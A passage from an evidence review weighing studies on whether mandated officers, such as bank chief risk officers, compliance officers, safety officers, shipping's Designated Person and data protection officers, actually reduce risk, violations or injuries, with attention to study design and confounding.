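As a second test, they used regression discontinuity to compare banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold, in a sample of banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets.

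*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 versions of these tests. The committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk, as Congress wanted, in 3% of them and with significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect.

If the mandate had no effect, about 2.5% of estimates would still be significant in each direction by chance at the usual 5% level. The share showing significantly lower risk is close to that, and the share showing significantly higher risk is well above it. This excess may not mean that the mandate raised risk, because the 120 estimates are not independent. They reuse the same banks and overlapping measures, so a single oddity in the data can produce many significant results.

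An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), with data up to 2015, shows how this could happen. In the main comparison, share price volatility at banks that had to appoint a CRO was higher than expected, by about 23% of the typical bank's level. But risk had jumped more during the financial crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards. This made the banks that had to appoint one look worse by comparison. The effect was no longer significant without the data from 2008 and 2009.

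This result is evidence against the view that a mandated CRO makes a bank noticeably safer. It also gives little support to Pernell and colleagues' licensing argument, which predicts rising risk even at banks that appointed a CRO because they were ordered to. The 2019 version found no significant increase in these banks' use of derivatives, whether or not the crisis years were included.

The symbolic view fits better, since it predicts appointments without much change in conduct. Banks did write more about risk. In the 2019 version, the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in banks' filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, with no significant difference between the treated and comparison groups. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that some banks looked at their risks more closely and took less risk, while others decided they could safely take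 more. Average risk could then stay the same even though CROs influenced decisions at many banks.

### Four banks without a risk chief

The evidence on CROs is much thinner than the number of estimates suggests. In the 2019 version, 14 banks had to add a risk committee and 38 already had one, while only 4 had to add a CRO and 19 already had one. With four treated banks, a merger or a bad year at one could noticeably change the result, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from CROs.

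The regression discontinuity test could not measure the effect of chief risk officers because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold. In the 2019 version, only two suitable banks had between $30 billion and $50 billion in assets, and one had between $50 billion and $70 billion. The finding that risk does not change abruptly at a regulatory threshold therefore applies only to risk committees.

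The mandate could not have changed much overall, though, because 19 of the 23 largest banks already had a CRO. If each of the four new CROs had reduced risk at their own bank by 20%, the average reduction across all 23 banks would have been about 3.5%.

The law also may not have prompted all four appointments. The researchers dated the mandate from July 2010, but the Federal Reserve did not propose the CRO requirement until December 2011. A bank that appointed a CRO before then may have had its own reasons or expected the rule.

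The researchers also could not reliably tell from banks' public filings whether a CRO had the relevant experience and direct reporting line that the rules require. They counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a CRO, including a "chief credit risk officer", so they treated powerful and powerless CROs the same. Other researchers have measured the strength of banks' risk management and reached more favourable conclusions, which are relevant to whether independence and resources matter.

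Risk fell considerably in both groups after the Act, and slightly more at banks that already had a committee or CRO. Part of the fall reflects the end of the financial crisis. Stress tests and other provisions of the Act may also have contributed, and if they affected the two groups differently, they could have hidden a small effect of the CRO.

Whether banks became safer depends partly on the measure. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* found that complex bank holding companies affected by the Act took on more credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. One possible explanation it gives is that their risk management became weaker and less independent. If that is right, a bank can have the required officer and still give less attention to risk.

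Share price volatility also provides little warning of an unusual loss. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a CRO when a trading strategy run from London lost it $6 billion that year. JPMorgan might have had more such losses without a CRO, so this one doesn't show that CROs are useless. But preventing them is a large part of the job, and a sample of fewer than 100 banks over 14 years contains too few of these losses to show whether CROs help.

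Most importantly, these measures capture financial risk, not violations. At Wells Fargo, managers gave branch staff strong incentives to sell customers more products, and many employees responded by signing customers up without their consent. Armour and colleagues note that the strategy was profitable. While it lasted, it could have made the bank look healthy on most of the Dodd-Frank study's measures. Wells Fargo fired more than 5,000 employees over the fraud. After the scandal broke in September 2016, it paid more than $4 billion in fines and settlements, much of it over problems that came to light later. Regulators found many weaknesses in its compliance programmes.

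### Senior compliance chiefs and foreign bribery

One study, *To control or to compromise?* (Liu, Xu and Liu, 2021), does look at violations. It found that the higher a company's chief compliance officer ranked in its management, the more likely the company was to violate the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits American companies from bribing foreign officials.

Liu and colleagues interpret the promotion of a CCO as a "compromise" instead of a "control", meaning that it lets the company take more compliance risk. A company might, for example, enter a market where officials expect bribes because it trusts its CCO to keep it out of trouble. This resembles the licensing argument about CROs. Liu and colleagues also found that companies with a more senior CCO paid their auditors more, even when the companies had not violated the law. They took this as a sign that auditors had noticed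 the extra risk.

Reverse causation could explain the same pattern, since the risk of bribery may lead companies to give their CCO a senior position. A company that works in countries where bribery is common has good reason to do this, as does one that has just discovered a bribe.

Companies with a senior CCO can have a higher bribery rate than others even if the CCO reduces bribery, because companies in risky places may be more likely to appoint one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies work in high-risk countries, where 10% of companies pay bribes, and the other 800 work in places where 1% do. Half of the high-risk companies have a senior CCO, but only a tenth of the others do. If the CCO's rank makes no difference, about 6% of companies with a senior CCO will pay bribes, against 2.1% of the rest. If a senior CCO halves the chance of bribery, the rate at those companies will be 3%, which is still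 higher than 2.1%. Researchers can adjust for where companies operate, but they can't easily measure everything that makes bribery likely.

The detection effect is another possible explanation. A senior CCO may have the budget to audit a foreign subsidiary and enough influence to persuade the chief executive to report what the audit finds. American prosecutors treat companies more leniently if they report their own misconduct.

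The higher audit fees fit reverse causation well, because auditors tend to charge more for companies with complicated foreign operations. Detection explains them less well, since fees were higher even at companies with no violation. But the higher fees do not rule out the explanation Liu and colleagues prefer.

The dates of the bribes and promotions would help separate these possibilities. Bribery schemes can run for years before anyone discovers them, and a promotion cannot have caused bribes that began before it. Knowing whether the company or an outsider discovered each bribe would also help.

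These companies chose how senior to make their CCO, so the finding is weak evidence that promoting a CCO leads to bribery, and it doesn't test the effect of a mandate. It is still a good reason not to treat a CCO's rank as proof of honest conduct.

### What the officer adds to the programme

Companies usually introduce an officer along with policies, training and a hotline, so studies that measured these separately are useful. The best example is a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law, which covers matters such as price-fixing and misleading advertising.

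The Australian regulator could not pursue many cases itself. In 2003–04 it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. It therefore encouraged companies to police themselves, and expected larger ones to put a qualified director or senior manager in charge of compliance. The law did not require every company to do this, but the regulator almost always demanded a compliance programme when it settled a case.

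*Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006) found that many companies had only limited compliance programmes. Only 30% said they had a dedicated function for this area of law, and about 59% had less than the equivalent of one full-time employee working on it. Some of these may have had a compliance officer who covered many laws, so the figures may understate their staffing. But companies also tended to adopt the easier parts of a programme. While 91% had a clear system for handling customer complaints, only 12% had disciplined an employee for breaking their compliance policy in the previous five years.

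Parker and Nielsen also asked how managers dealt with compliance in practice, such as whether they always investigated failures. Companies with more compliance staff scored better on these questions. Companies that the regulator had investigated had more training, reporting and disciplinary measures, but not significantly more compliance staff. This suggests that a regulator can get a company to add procedures without adding compliance staff.

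Rosen, Parker and Nielsen (2012), in *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, used the same survey to ask whether it mattered who was in charge. Of the 999 respondents, 85 were compliance officers, and most of the others were finance officers, business executives, lawyers or company secretaries. The researchers controlled for the company's size and resources, whether the regulator had investigated it, and its perceived likelihood of being caught breaking the law.

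Organisations with a compliance officer in charge had fuller compliance programmes in every respect, including complaints handling, training, whistleblower protection and discipline. But the researchers found a "fairly weak" link between having such an officer and what managers did in practice, and they suspected that much of the extra structure was symbolic.

That may be a little too pessimistic. Rosen and colleagues reported standardised coefficients, which tend to look small for a rare category, and only about 9% of respondents were compliance officers. When the coefficients are converted into a direct comparison, companies with a compliance officer in charge scored about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much companies vary) higher on practice than companies with a finance officer in charge, and about half a standard deviation higher on measuring compliance and disciplining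 staff.

Even a quarter of a standard deviation may overstate the officer's effect, because the person answering the questions was usually in charge of compliance. A compliance officer who reports that the company always investigates failures is partly rating their own work. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that companies that wanted a strong programme may have hired a compliance officer to run it, so it is unclear which led to the other. Neither analysis measured whether companies with officers broke the law less often.

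The fear of being caught seemed to matter more than who was in charge. Companies reported better practice when they thought customers, competitors or others were likely to complain about a violation, or when they expected the regulator to act. noyb's respondents said something similar about fines. The fear of being caught may also explain why an officer achieves more in some companies than in others, since a warning is more persuasive when managers expect someone outside to notice the problem.

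*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. Companies with stronger programmes did not have fewer violations, although those with falling profits had more. Government inspectors record these violations, so the count should depend less on an officer's vigilance than a company's own records would. But an ethics programme may have little to do with whether a machine has a guard, and the study cannot separate an officer's effect from that of a code of conduct or training. Some studies have found modestly fewer violations at companies with systems designed specifically for regulatory compliance.

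### Investment advisers who left the SEC's register

The SEC's CCO rule, which took effect in 2004, covers only advisers registered with the SEC. Smaller advisers, generally those managing less than $25 million, registered with their states instead. Comparing the two groups before and after 2004 would be a reasonable test of the rule, especially if it used client complaints as the outcome, since these do not depend on the CCO finding anything. The comparison would not separate the CCO's effect from that of the rule's other requirements.

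Dodd-Frank moved most advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from SEC to state supervision. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compares them with advisers who stayed with the SEC, using difference-in-differences. Client complaints against the advisers who moved rose by 30% to 40% of the usual rate.

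The move also took those advisers outside the SEC's CCO rule, but it doesn't clearly show what happens when a mandate ends, because an adviser could keep its CCO and some states had their own compliance rules. Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources, which suggests that weaker supervision was the main cause. As with California's safety inspections, this is better evidence for outside oversight than for a named officer.

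### Compliance officers at the largest online platforms

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act is one of the strongest officer mandates in any of these fields. It requires each online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources to do its work. The head of compliance must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, and the company cannot remove them without that body's approval.

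The head of compliance also has unusually specific duties. They include checking that the company has identified the serious risks its service creates, such as harm to children or to elections, and has taken reasonable steps to reduce them. An AI risk officer might have similar duties. But Article 41 does not let the head of compliance block a new feature.

The Act also requires an outside audit every year, and the largest platforms published the first round in late 2024. An auditor must assess each duty separately, including the duty to have a compliance function, and one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform can therefore have an independent compliance function and still fail its audit for, say, a misleading design. The audits can show whether a platform has set up the compliance function the law requires, but not whether it would have behaved worse without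 one.

The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, as plants in Gujarat normally did before Duflo and colleagues' experiment. The head of compliance organises and supervises the company's side of the audit, which also assesses the head's own department. The European Commission can check the results through its own investigations, so its enforcement decisions are more independent evidence of conduct than the audits.

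The Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could pay for a "verified" account without X properly checking who they were. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these violations concerned the compliance function.

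X had been required to have that function since August 2023, and the Commission had told the company in July 2024 that it believed all three practices were illegal. So for more than a year, X's management did not need a compliance officer to discover the problem. Management disagreed with the regulator or was unwilling to make the necessary changes, and an officer with no power to change the product could do little about either.

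The Commission had also objected to TikTok's advertising archive, but TikTok promised to fix the problems, and the Commission made those promises binding on the day it fined X. Both companies had to appoint a head of compliance, so the mandate alone cannot explain their different responses. The quality of their officers might have contributed, but so might their managers' attitudes to regulation and the cost of the changes.

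Although TikTok cooperated on advertisements, its compliance function may not have dealt with the larger risks. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that features such as endless scrolling and automatic video play made the app addictive, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm this could cause. Those features help TikTok sell advertising by keeping users watching. Changing them would cost much more than improving an archive of advertisements, so a head of compliance who proposes changing them is likely to meet far more resistance.

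## Do safety officers reduce injuries?

Research on workplace safety has better outcome data than research on privacy or banking, because employers, insurers and governments all keep records of injuries. Whether a roofer fell and broke a leg is also easier to establish than whether TikTok has adequately assessed the harm of endless scrolling, which is a matter of judgement. There is much less data on safety officers themselves, because most studies test a whole safety programme, of which the officer is only one part.

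### What injury records leave out

Many injuries never reach the records. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2011), a RAND study by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, cites an official estimate that California never receives about a quarter of the injury reports that insurers must send it. Small workplaces seem to report least. More than half of the firms without a written safety programme had fewer than 20 employees. Inspectors found about twice as many safety violations at these firms as at firms that complied with the rule requiring a programme, yet their injury records were slightly better. The researchers suspected under-reporting, although insurance data that are less prone to it showed the same pattern.

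Changes in insurance can also alter recorded injury rates without affecting safety. California restricted injured workers' benefits in 1993, and its recorded injury rate then fell faster than the national rate. Mendeloff and colleagues think the restrictions probably explain a substantial share of that fall.

*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare firms in Alberta, Canada, that had passed a voluntary safety audit with similar firms that had not. The firms that passed had 14% fewer injuries that cost work time, but only 3% fewer when the count included injuries that led to modified duties. So part of the apparent gain probably came from employers giving injured workers light duties instead of time off, which moves an injury into a milder category.

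The bias can run the other way after a new law. *Workers' behavior after safety regulations* (Delgado-Cubillo and Martín Román, 2023) reports that Spain's recorded accident rates rose after its 1995 safety act. Counting only nonfatal injuries can also make an improvement in safety look like a failure. If a harness turns a fatal fall into a broken leg, the injury count goes up by one.

### California's rule and its paper programmes

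California's rule requires employers to train workers and correct hazards as well as name someone responsible for safety. To test it, Mendeloff and colleagues first compared workplace deaths in the state with those elsewhere. The death rate did not fall faster in California than elsewhere after the rule took effect in 1991. In construction, the sector with the most deaths, California's decline was in the middle of the range for large states.

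In the more informative test, the researchers measured how each workplace's injury rate changed after an inspection, allowing for its industry, the year and any penalty. If the rule works, injury rates should fall more at workplaces cited for breaking it, once they comply, than at other inspected workplaces. The researchers analysed inspections prompted by accidents separately, because an employer may become more careful after a serious accident even without an inspection.

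The main sample had 475 workplaces whose inspection did not follow an accident. Injury rates fell by about 20% where inspectors had cited a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries. (The 2011 draft gives both 22% and 26%, but the underlying estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 20%.) If citations had no effect, a result this large would occur about 7% of the time, so it falls short of the usual 5% standard. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the test with the state's incomplete injury reports.

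Injuries did not fall where inspectors cited only the lack of a written programme. RAND's announcement of the final results, published by Medical Xpress as *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), reports that inspectors cited the specific failures in about 5% of inspections and only the missing document in another 20%. The average penalty for the missing document was $150. Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked to see the document and went no further. Mendeloff called the rule's safety effects "real, but not very large" and thought these document-only inspections were the main reason they weren't larger.

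Employers cited once usually complied by the next inspection. But first inspections found violations as often in 2007 as in 1993. The state inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of its more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so many employers may not have expected a visit, and some may never have heard of the rule. This fits the finding that randomised inspections in California reduced injuries at employers already subject to the rule.

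### A much larger effect in construction

*The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (Blatter, Rao and colleagues, 2014) reached a far more favourable conclusion about the same kind of mandate. It covered plumbing, painting, electrical and roofing contractors in 41 states from 1982 to 2008, and compared changes in injury rates in states that required safety programmes with changes in states that did not. It adjusted for factors including wages, unemployment, insurance premiums and the age of the workforce.

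Where few construction workers belonged to unions, injury rates were 32% lower under a mandate, and the rate of injuries that caused missed workdays was 38% lower. The effect shrank as union membership rose. Blatter and colleagues attribute this to the joint training schemes that unions and contractors already run.

The two studies looked at different industries. RAND left out construction because it could not reliably match inspections of building sites to firms' injury records. Construction is more dangerous than most work, and California's version of the rule for building sites also requires supervisors to hold crew safety meetings at least every ten working days. The studies also made different comparisons. A comparison of states includes any gain from employers that start training workers before an inspector arrives, but RAND's test of citations misses it.

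However, when states are compared, the effects of other changes can look like effects of the mandate. California cut workers' benefits two years after its safety rule began, which would have reduced recorded injuries even if building sites stayed as dangerous as before. Blatter and colleagues adjusted for insurance premiums but not for benefits, and they gave more weight to states with large construction workforces, so California probably strongly influenced the result. They had no data on deaths or on how strictly states enforced their mandates.

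The 32% fall is also more than twice the fall of about 12% that the federal safety agency expected across all industries if every state had a mandate. Californian construction deaths did not fall faster than deaths elsewhere, as one would expect if the mandate had reduced serious injuries on building sites by more than a third. The mandate may well have helped non-union contractors, who had the least training, but the true effect is probably smaller than 32%. Neither study measured what the named person contributed.

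### Committees and worker delegates

Other American research tests laws on committees and programmes more than laws on officers. Smitha and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*, compared four types of state law using data on manufacturing from 1992 to 1997:

| Type of law | Link with lower injury rates |
|---|---|
| Safety committees | Strong (p = 0.001) |
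| Safety programmes | Borderline (p = 0.06) |
| Safety services from insurers | Depended on the statistical model |
| Targeting of dangerous employers | None clear |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if the law made no difference. It does not measure the size of the effect. Blatter and colleagues report that Smitha's estimates for programme laws ranged from a 4% to a 13% fall in injuries, depending on the model. They also report that RAND researchers criticised the results because they relied heavily on a few states and because more generous benefits for injured workers oddly appeared to reduce reported injuries. The data start after California's rule took effect, so they cannot be used to compare injuries there before and after the rule.

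RAND's study of Pennsylvania is less encouraging about committees. The state gives employers a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. Injury rates at these employers did not fall more than at others, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. Among employers with committees, injury rates fell more at those that complied well with the requirements than at those that complied badly. This may be because well-run firms are better at both committees and safety. Training may have mattered too. Mendeloff and colleagues cite an evaluation of about 500 firms in a Pennsylvania programme in which training committee members was the best predictor of fewer injuries.

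In Spain, workers can have a prevention delegate, a colleague who represents them on safety. *The Role of the Unitary Prevention Delegates in the Participative Management* reports that the odds of a minor accident were 36% lower at workplaces with a delegate, after adjusting for differences between workplaces. It did not find the same effect on serious accidents, but these are rarer, so an effect would be harder to detect. The result may not apply to safety officers, because they answer to the employer instead of representing workers.

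### Safety officers on building sites

Several places require safety officers, but researchers do not appear to have isolated the officers' effect on injuries in any of them. The most striking trend is in Hong Kong, which requires large building contractors to employ a safety officer. Its construction accident rate fell from 374 per 1,000 workers in 1989 to about 47 roughly two decades later.

The officers can't be credited with all of that, because the government made many other changes. A brief to the Hong Kong Legislative Council proposed compulsory safety training and safety management systems because accident rates were still "unsatisfactorily high". More recently, the Hong Kong Ombudsman (2025) listed higher penalties, revised codes of practice, special enforcement operations and updated training, all introduced during a single investigation.

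Singapore requires a safety officer on building projects worth at least S$10 million. Comparing projects just above and below that value would not isolate the officer's effect, because projects of that size must also follow rules on safe design. The Legislative Council Secretariat's *Mandatory design requirements for construction safety in the United Kingdom and Singapore* (2025) describes how planners under such rules look for hazards before work starts and may, for example, have parts assembled on the ground so that nobody has to fit them at a height.

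South Korea's threshold is more promising. Workplaces with 50 or more employees must appoint a safety manager, which would allow a regression discontinuity study. The study would have to exclude 2022 and 2023, when the law that threatens executives with prison had the same threshold. Asia Business Daily's *Decline Continued in First Half, Followed by Two Consecutive Months of Rebound* reported in 2025 that the government plans to extend the duty gradually, taking account of each industry's risks, and to have shared safety managers visit smaller sites. If the duty reaches some industries years before others, researchers could compare injuries between them.

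South Korea has also had trouble finding enough qualified people. Asia Business Daily's *Experienced Field Workers Can Now Be Appointed as Safety Managers* reports that the labour ministry let people with more than five years of practical experience take the post at small and medium-sized firms after a training course. Many employers use contractors instead of hiring their own officer. *The roles of doctors, nurses, and industrial hygienists* reports that, of the 19,932 enterprises that had reported appointing a health officer, a related post, by March 2016, only 4,406 employed the officer themselves. A study of the mandate would therefore partly measure the effect of occasional visits by a contractor.

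A 1992 EU directive requires a safety coordinator on construction sites where several contractors work. Until the EU's highest court ruled against the exemption in 2010, Italy exempted private works that did not need planning permission (Gasteen, 2010, *Mandatory health and safety rules for construction sites*). The exempt works could have served as a comparison group, although most were probably small. Coordinators are supposed to start work at the design stage, yet three decades after the directive, *Occupational risk prevention in the European Union construction sector* (Martínez-Aires, López-Alonso and colleagues, 2024) still describes managing risks early in a project as a persistent challenge. Germany has required employers to engage safety specialists since the 1970s, but the duty is so broad that there is no obvious comparison group.

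Denmark created a better test in July 2002, when it stopped requiring firms with five to nine employees to have a safety organisation made up of managers and elected workers. *Enterprise size and risk of hospital treated injuries among manual construction workers*, a study plan, proposed using hospital records to check whether construction injuries then rose at those firms. These records do not depend on what employers choose to report. The result would concern a group rather than a single officer, but few other designs in this field avoid both reporting bias and the effects of employers' own choices.

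### The Designated Person at sea

Shipping's Designated Person is much closer to a chief compliance officer. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium, killing 193 people. New rules then required owners of such ferries to nominate a Designated Person to oversee their operation, according to the Hellenic Coast Guard. The International Safety Management Code extended the idea to international merchant shipping from July 1998. Cult of Sea's *Designated Person Ashore* describes the role as a shore-based one with direct access to the highest level of management. The Designated Person monitors the safety of each ship and must ensure that it gets enough resources and support.

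The Code does not define top management, so companies can disagree about how high the reporting line should go. A specialist in the Code complained in AFCAN's *The ISM designated person ashore* (2018) that certification bodies still accepted a company's chief executive as its Designated Person. A chief executive has access to top management but cannot act as an independent check on it.

*A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) compared accidents before and after the Code. The weighted accident count for Korean merchant ships was about 11% lower in 2013–2020 than in 1989–1996, a difference that could be due to chance. Korean fishing boats, which the Code does not cover, had a worse trend. Serious accidents in the world's merchant fleet fell after the late 1990s, but the data begin in 1997, too late to show the trend before the Code.

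The comparison with fishing boats is weaker than it looks. Within each period, the researchers paired the two fleets' years by rank instead of by date, matching the worst year in one fleet with the worst in the other. This makes the gap between the fleets look more consistent than it was. Fishing boats also differ from cargo ships in their crews, equipment and working conditions, any of which could have changed over three decades.

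Minor accidents on the Korean merchant ships rose by 58% between 2005–2012 and 2013–2020, while more serious ones declined. The rise may have occurred because crews became more willing to report small mishaps, which the Code encourages. Mok and colleagues also review earlier studies, including one that found a 12% fall in accidents caused by human error on Greek ships. All of these studies test the whole Code, including its procedures, audits and emergency drills, so they cannot show whether ships would have been less safe without a Designated Person but with the rest of the Code in place.

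### The named person and the rest of the programme

California's data come closest to separating the effect of the officer from that of the programme, because inspectors can cite employers separately for failing each duty. Mendeloff and colleagues checked whether employers cited for each failure already had worse insurance records than other inspected employers, and whether their injury rates fell afterwards. The last column below covers only inspections that did not follow an accident.

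| Duty the employer failed to meet | Citations, 1991–2007 | Link with a worse insurance record | Injury rate after the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person in charge | 599 | Weak | Too few cases |
| Make workers follow safe practices | 470 | None clear | Too few cases |
| Communicate with workers | 263 | Weak | Too few cases |
| Look for hazards | 701 | None clear | No clear change |
| Investigate injuries | 492 | Strong | No clear change |
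| Correct hazards | Not available | Strong | Not available |
| Train workers | 822 | Strong | Fell by about 36% |

Employers with nobody in charge had somewhat worse records, but a link that weak would appear by chance in about one test in ten, and the researchers tested seven duties. The evidence for training is better, though the 36% estimate is imprecise.

The 9,508 citations for having no written programme are also relevant because the programme has to identify the person in charge. An employer that wrote one after a citation therefore had to name someone, but injuries did not clearly fall at these workplaces. Adding a name to a document, along with the rest of the required text, seems to have achieved little. At a small firm, the owner had probably been in charge already.

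A capable safety officer could still matter a great deal. Someone has to arrange the training, find out why a worker was hurt and insist that the broken guard gets fixed. If an officer prevents injuries this way, then in a study that holds training and hazard correction constant, the benefit will show up as an effect of those measures and the officer will appear to add nothing. To find out whether requiring an officer helps, researchers would need to compare employers that all have to train workers and correct hazards, but only some of which must also appoint an officer. Researchers have compared the number of infection control staff in hospitals with infection rates, but the safety studies here have no similar measure of officers.

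There is not yet good evidence that a mandated officer prevents injuries beyond what training, hazard correction and inspection achieve. The best case for the mandate is that it may make employers more likely to train workers and correct hazards. To encourage this, Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find a hazard ask managers why their safety programme had not prevented it, much as British inspectors ask about an employer's risk assessment. The person named in the programme would be the obvious one to answer, and would have a reason to fix the next hazard before the inspector returned.

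## Do independence and resources decide whether an officer works?

Supporters of officer mandates can respond to the disappointing results from banks and workplaces by arguing that many of the officers were probably too weak to achieve anything. A shop owner who names herself as the person responsible for a safety programme is poor evidence of what an officer with authority, staff and a secure job could do.

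To test this reply, researchers have to measure an officer's strength separately from the officer's success. A few studies have done so, mostly at banks and hospitals, and their results are more favourable than those of studies that measure only whether an organisation has an officer. However, careful organisations may be more likely to choose strong officers.

### Stronger risk chiefs at American banks

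Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management in each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent members had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

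The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, that would mean a loss of between 4.1% and 4.4% instead of 4.7%.

Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

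A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful CRO and take fewer risks, so the CRO may not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Many banks lost money in the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and if banks learn from such losses, the worst hit should have strengthened their risk management the most. Instead, their risk management index stayed lower than other banks' over the following decade, which suggests that some banks have a persistently more careless culture.

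Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, and the link with lower tail risk remained. But a bank's attitude to risk might also change, leading it to promote its CRO and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by using only the part of each bank's index that they could predict from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, and they again found the link. This test assumes that the behaviour of similar-sized banks is related to a bank's later risk only through that bank's own index, which is doubtful because banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and supervisors. They conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

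It is also unclear how much the officer contributed. When the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were linked mainly to better committees. Over the whole period, banks that paid their CRO relatively well had lower tail risk than other banks, but neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. The pay measure is also rough, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. The CRO was one of them in about a fifth of cases, and the researchers had to estimate the rest.

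Pernell and colleagues studied large American banks over the same years and found that those with a CRO held more of the riskier derivatives. The two results can both be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management, and such a bank could still lose less than others on its worst days. They also cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and others, which found that borrowers defaulted less often at lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. Default rates reflect the quality of a lender's decisions more directly than share prices do, although careful lenders may again be the ones that pay their risk managers well.

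### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied the CRO's reporting line and shareholders' returns at 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Shareholders lost 38% on average, and whether the CRO sat on the executive board made no significant difference.

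Aebi and colleagues could find out who the CRO reported to at only 85 of the larger banks, where the average loss was 26%. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better than the rest, depending on which other characteristics the researchers adjusted for, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse. They think this is because a chief executive who wants fast growth has reason to play down the CRO's warnings.

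These very large differences depend on very few banks. The CRO reported to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. If one of those six lost 95% of its value instead of the average 26%, the group's average return would fall by more than 11 percentage points. The gap between the two groups was also about twice the average loss in the sample, which is hard to attribute to the CRO's reporting line.

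The researchers recorded reporting lines in 2006, before the losses, so the losses cannot have caused them. But a board that insists on hearing from the CRO directly probably watches risk more closely in other ways too. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out, although the result held when they adjusted for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis.

Their result for risk committees suggests that having a committee is not enough if it rarely meets. Banks with a risk committee did worse than those without one, but did better the more often the committee met. In the main estimates, banks with a committee outperformed those without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year. The average committee met about four times.

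Share returns are also an odd measure of a CRO's success. As Aebi and colleagues point out, a CRO who restrains risky lending may reduce profits for years before the caution proves justified in a crisis. The study does not test the dual reporting line the Federal Reserve now requires, to both the risk committee and the chief executive.

### Protection from dismissal

EU law protects a data protection officer (DPO) from being dismissed for doing the job, a protection that neither bank study measured. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU considered whether a country may also protect a DPO from dismissal for other reasons.

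A German company hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its DPO two weeks later. In July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both jobs. German law allows an employer to dismiss a DPO only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and the lower courts held that restructuring was not such a reason. The CJEU decided that EU law permits this stronger protection, as long as an employer can still remove a DPO who lacks the necessary skills or does not do the job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld the German rule in August 2022, according to Bird & Bird's *Reichweite des Kündigungs- und Abberufungsschutzes des Datenschutzbeauftragten*.

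So the same officer can be much safer from dismissal in one country than in another. Under the GDPR alone, an employer may dismiss a DPO for reasons unrelated to the DPO's work, and a company that wants to remove a troublesome DPO may be able to find such a reason. The cost of unlawfully dismissing a DPO is also uncertain in some places. Belgian law, for example, sets no specific compensation (Chambers, *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*), so employers have to guess what a court would award.

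No published study appears to compare privacy violations at organisations with strongly and weakly protected DPOs. The case for protection rests on argument and on interviews such as Bamberger and Mulligan's. If companies often hire contractors to avoid a protected employee, as some of those interviewees said, strong protection may help the officers who have it but leave more companies with a distant contractor. Strong protection can also keep a bad officer in place, because incompetence may be hard for an employer to prove.

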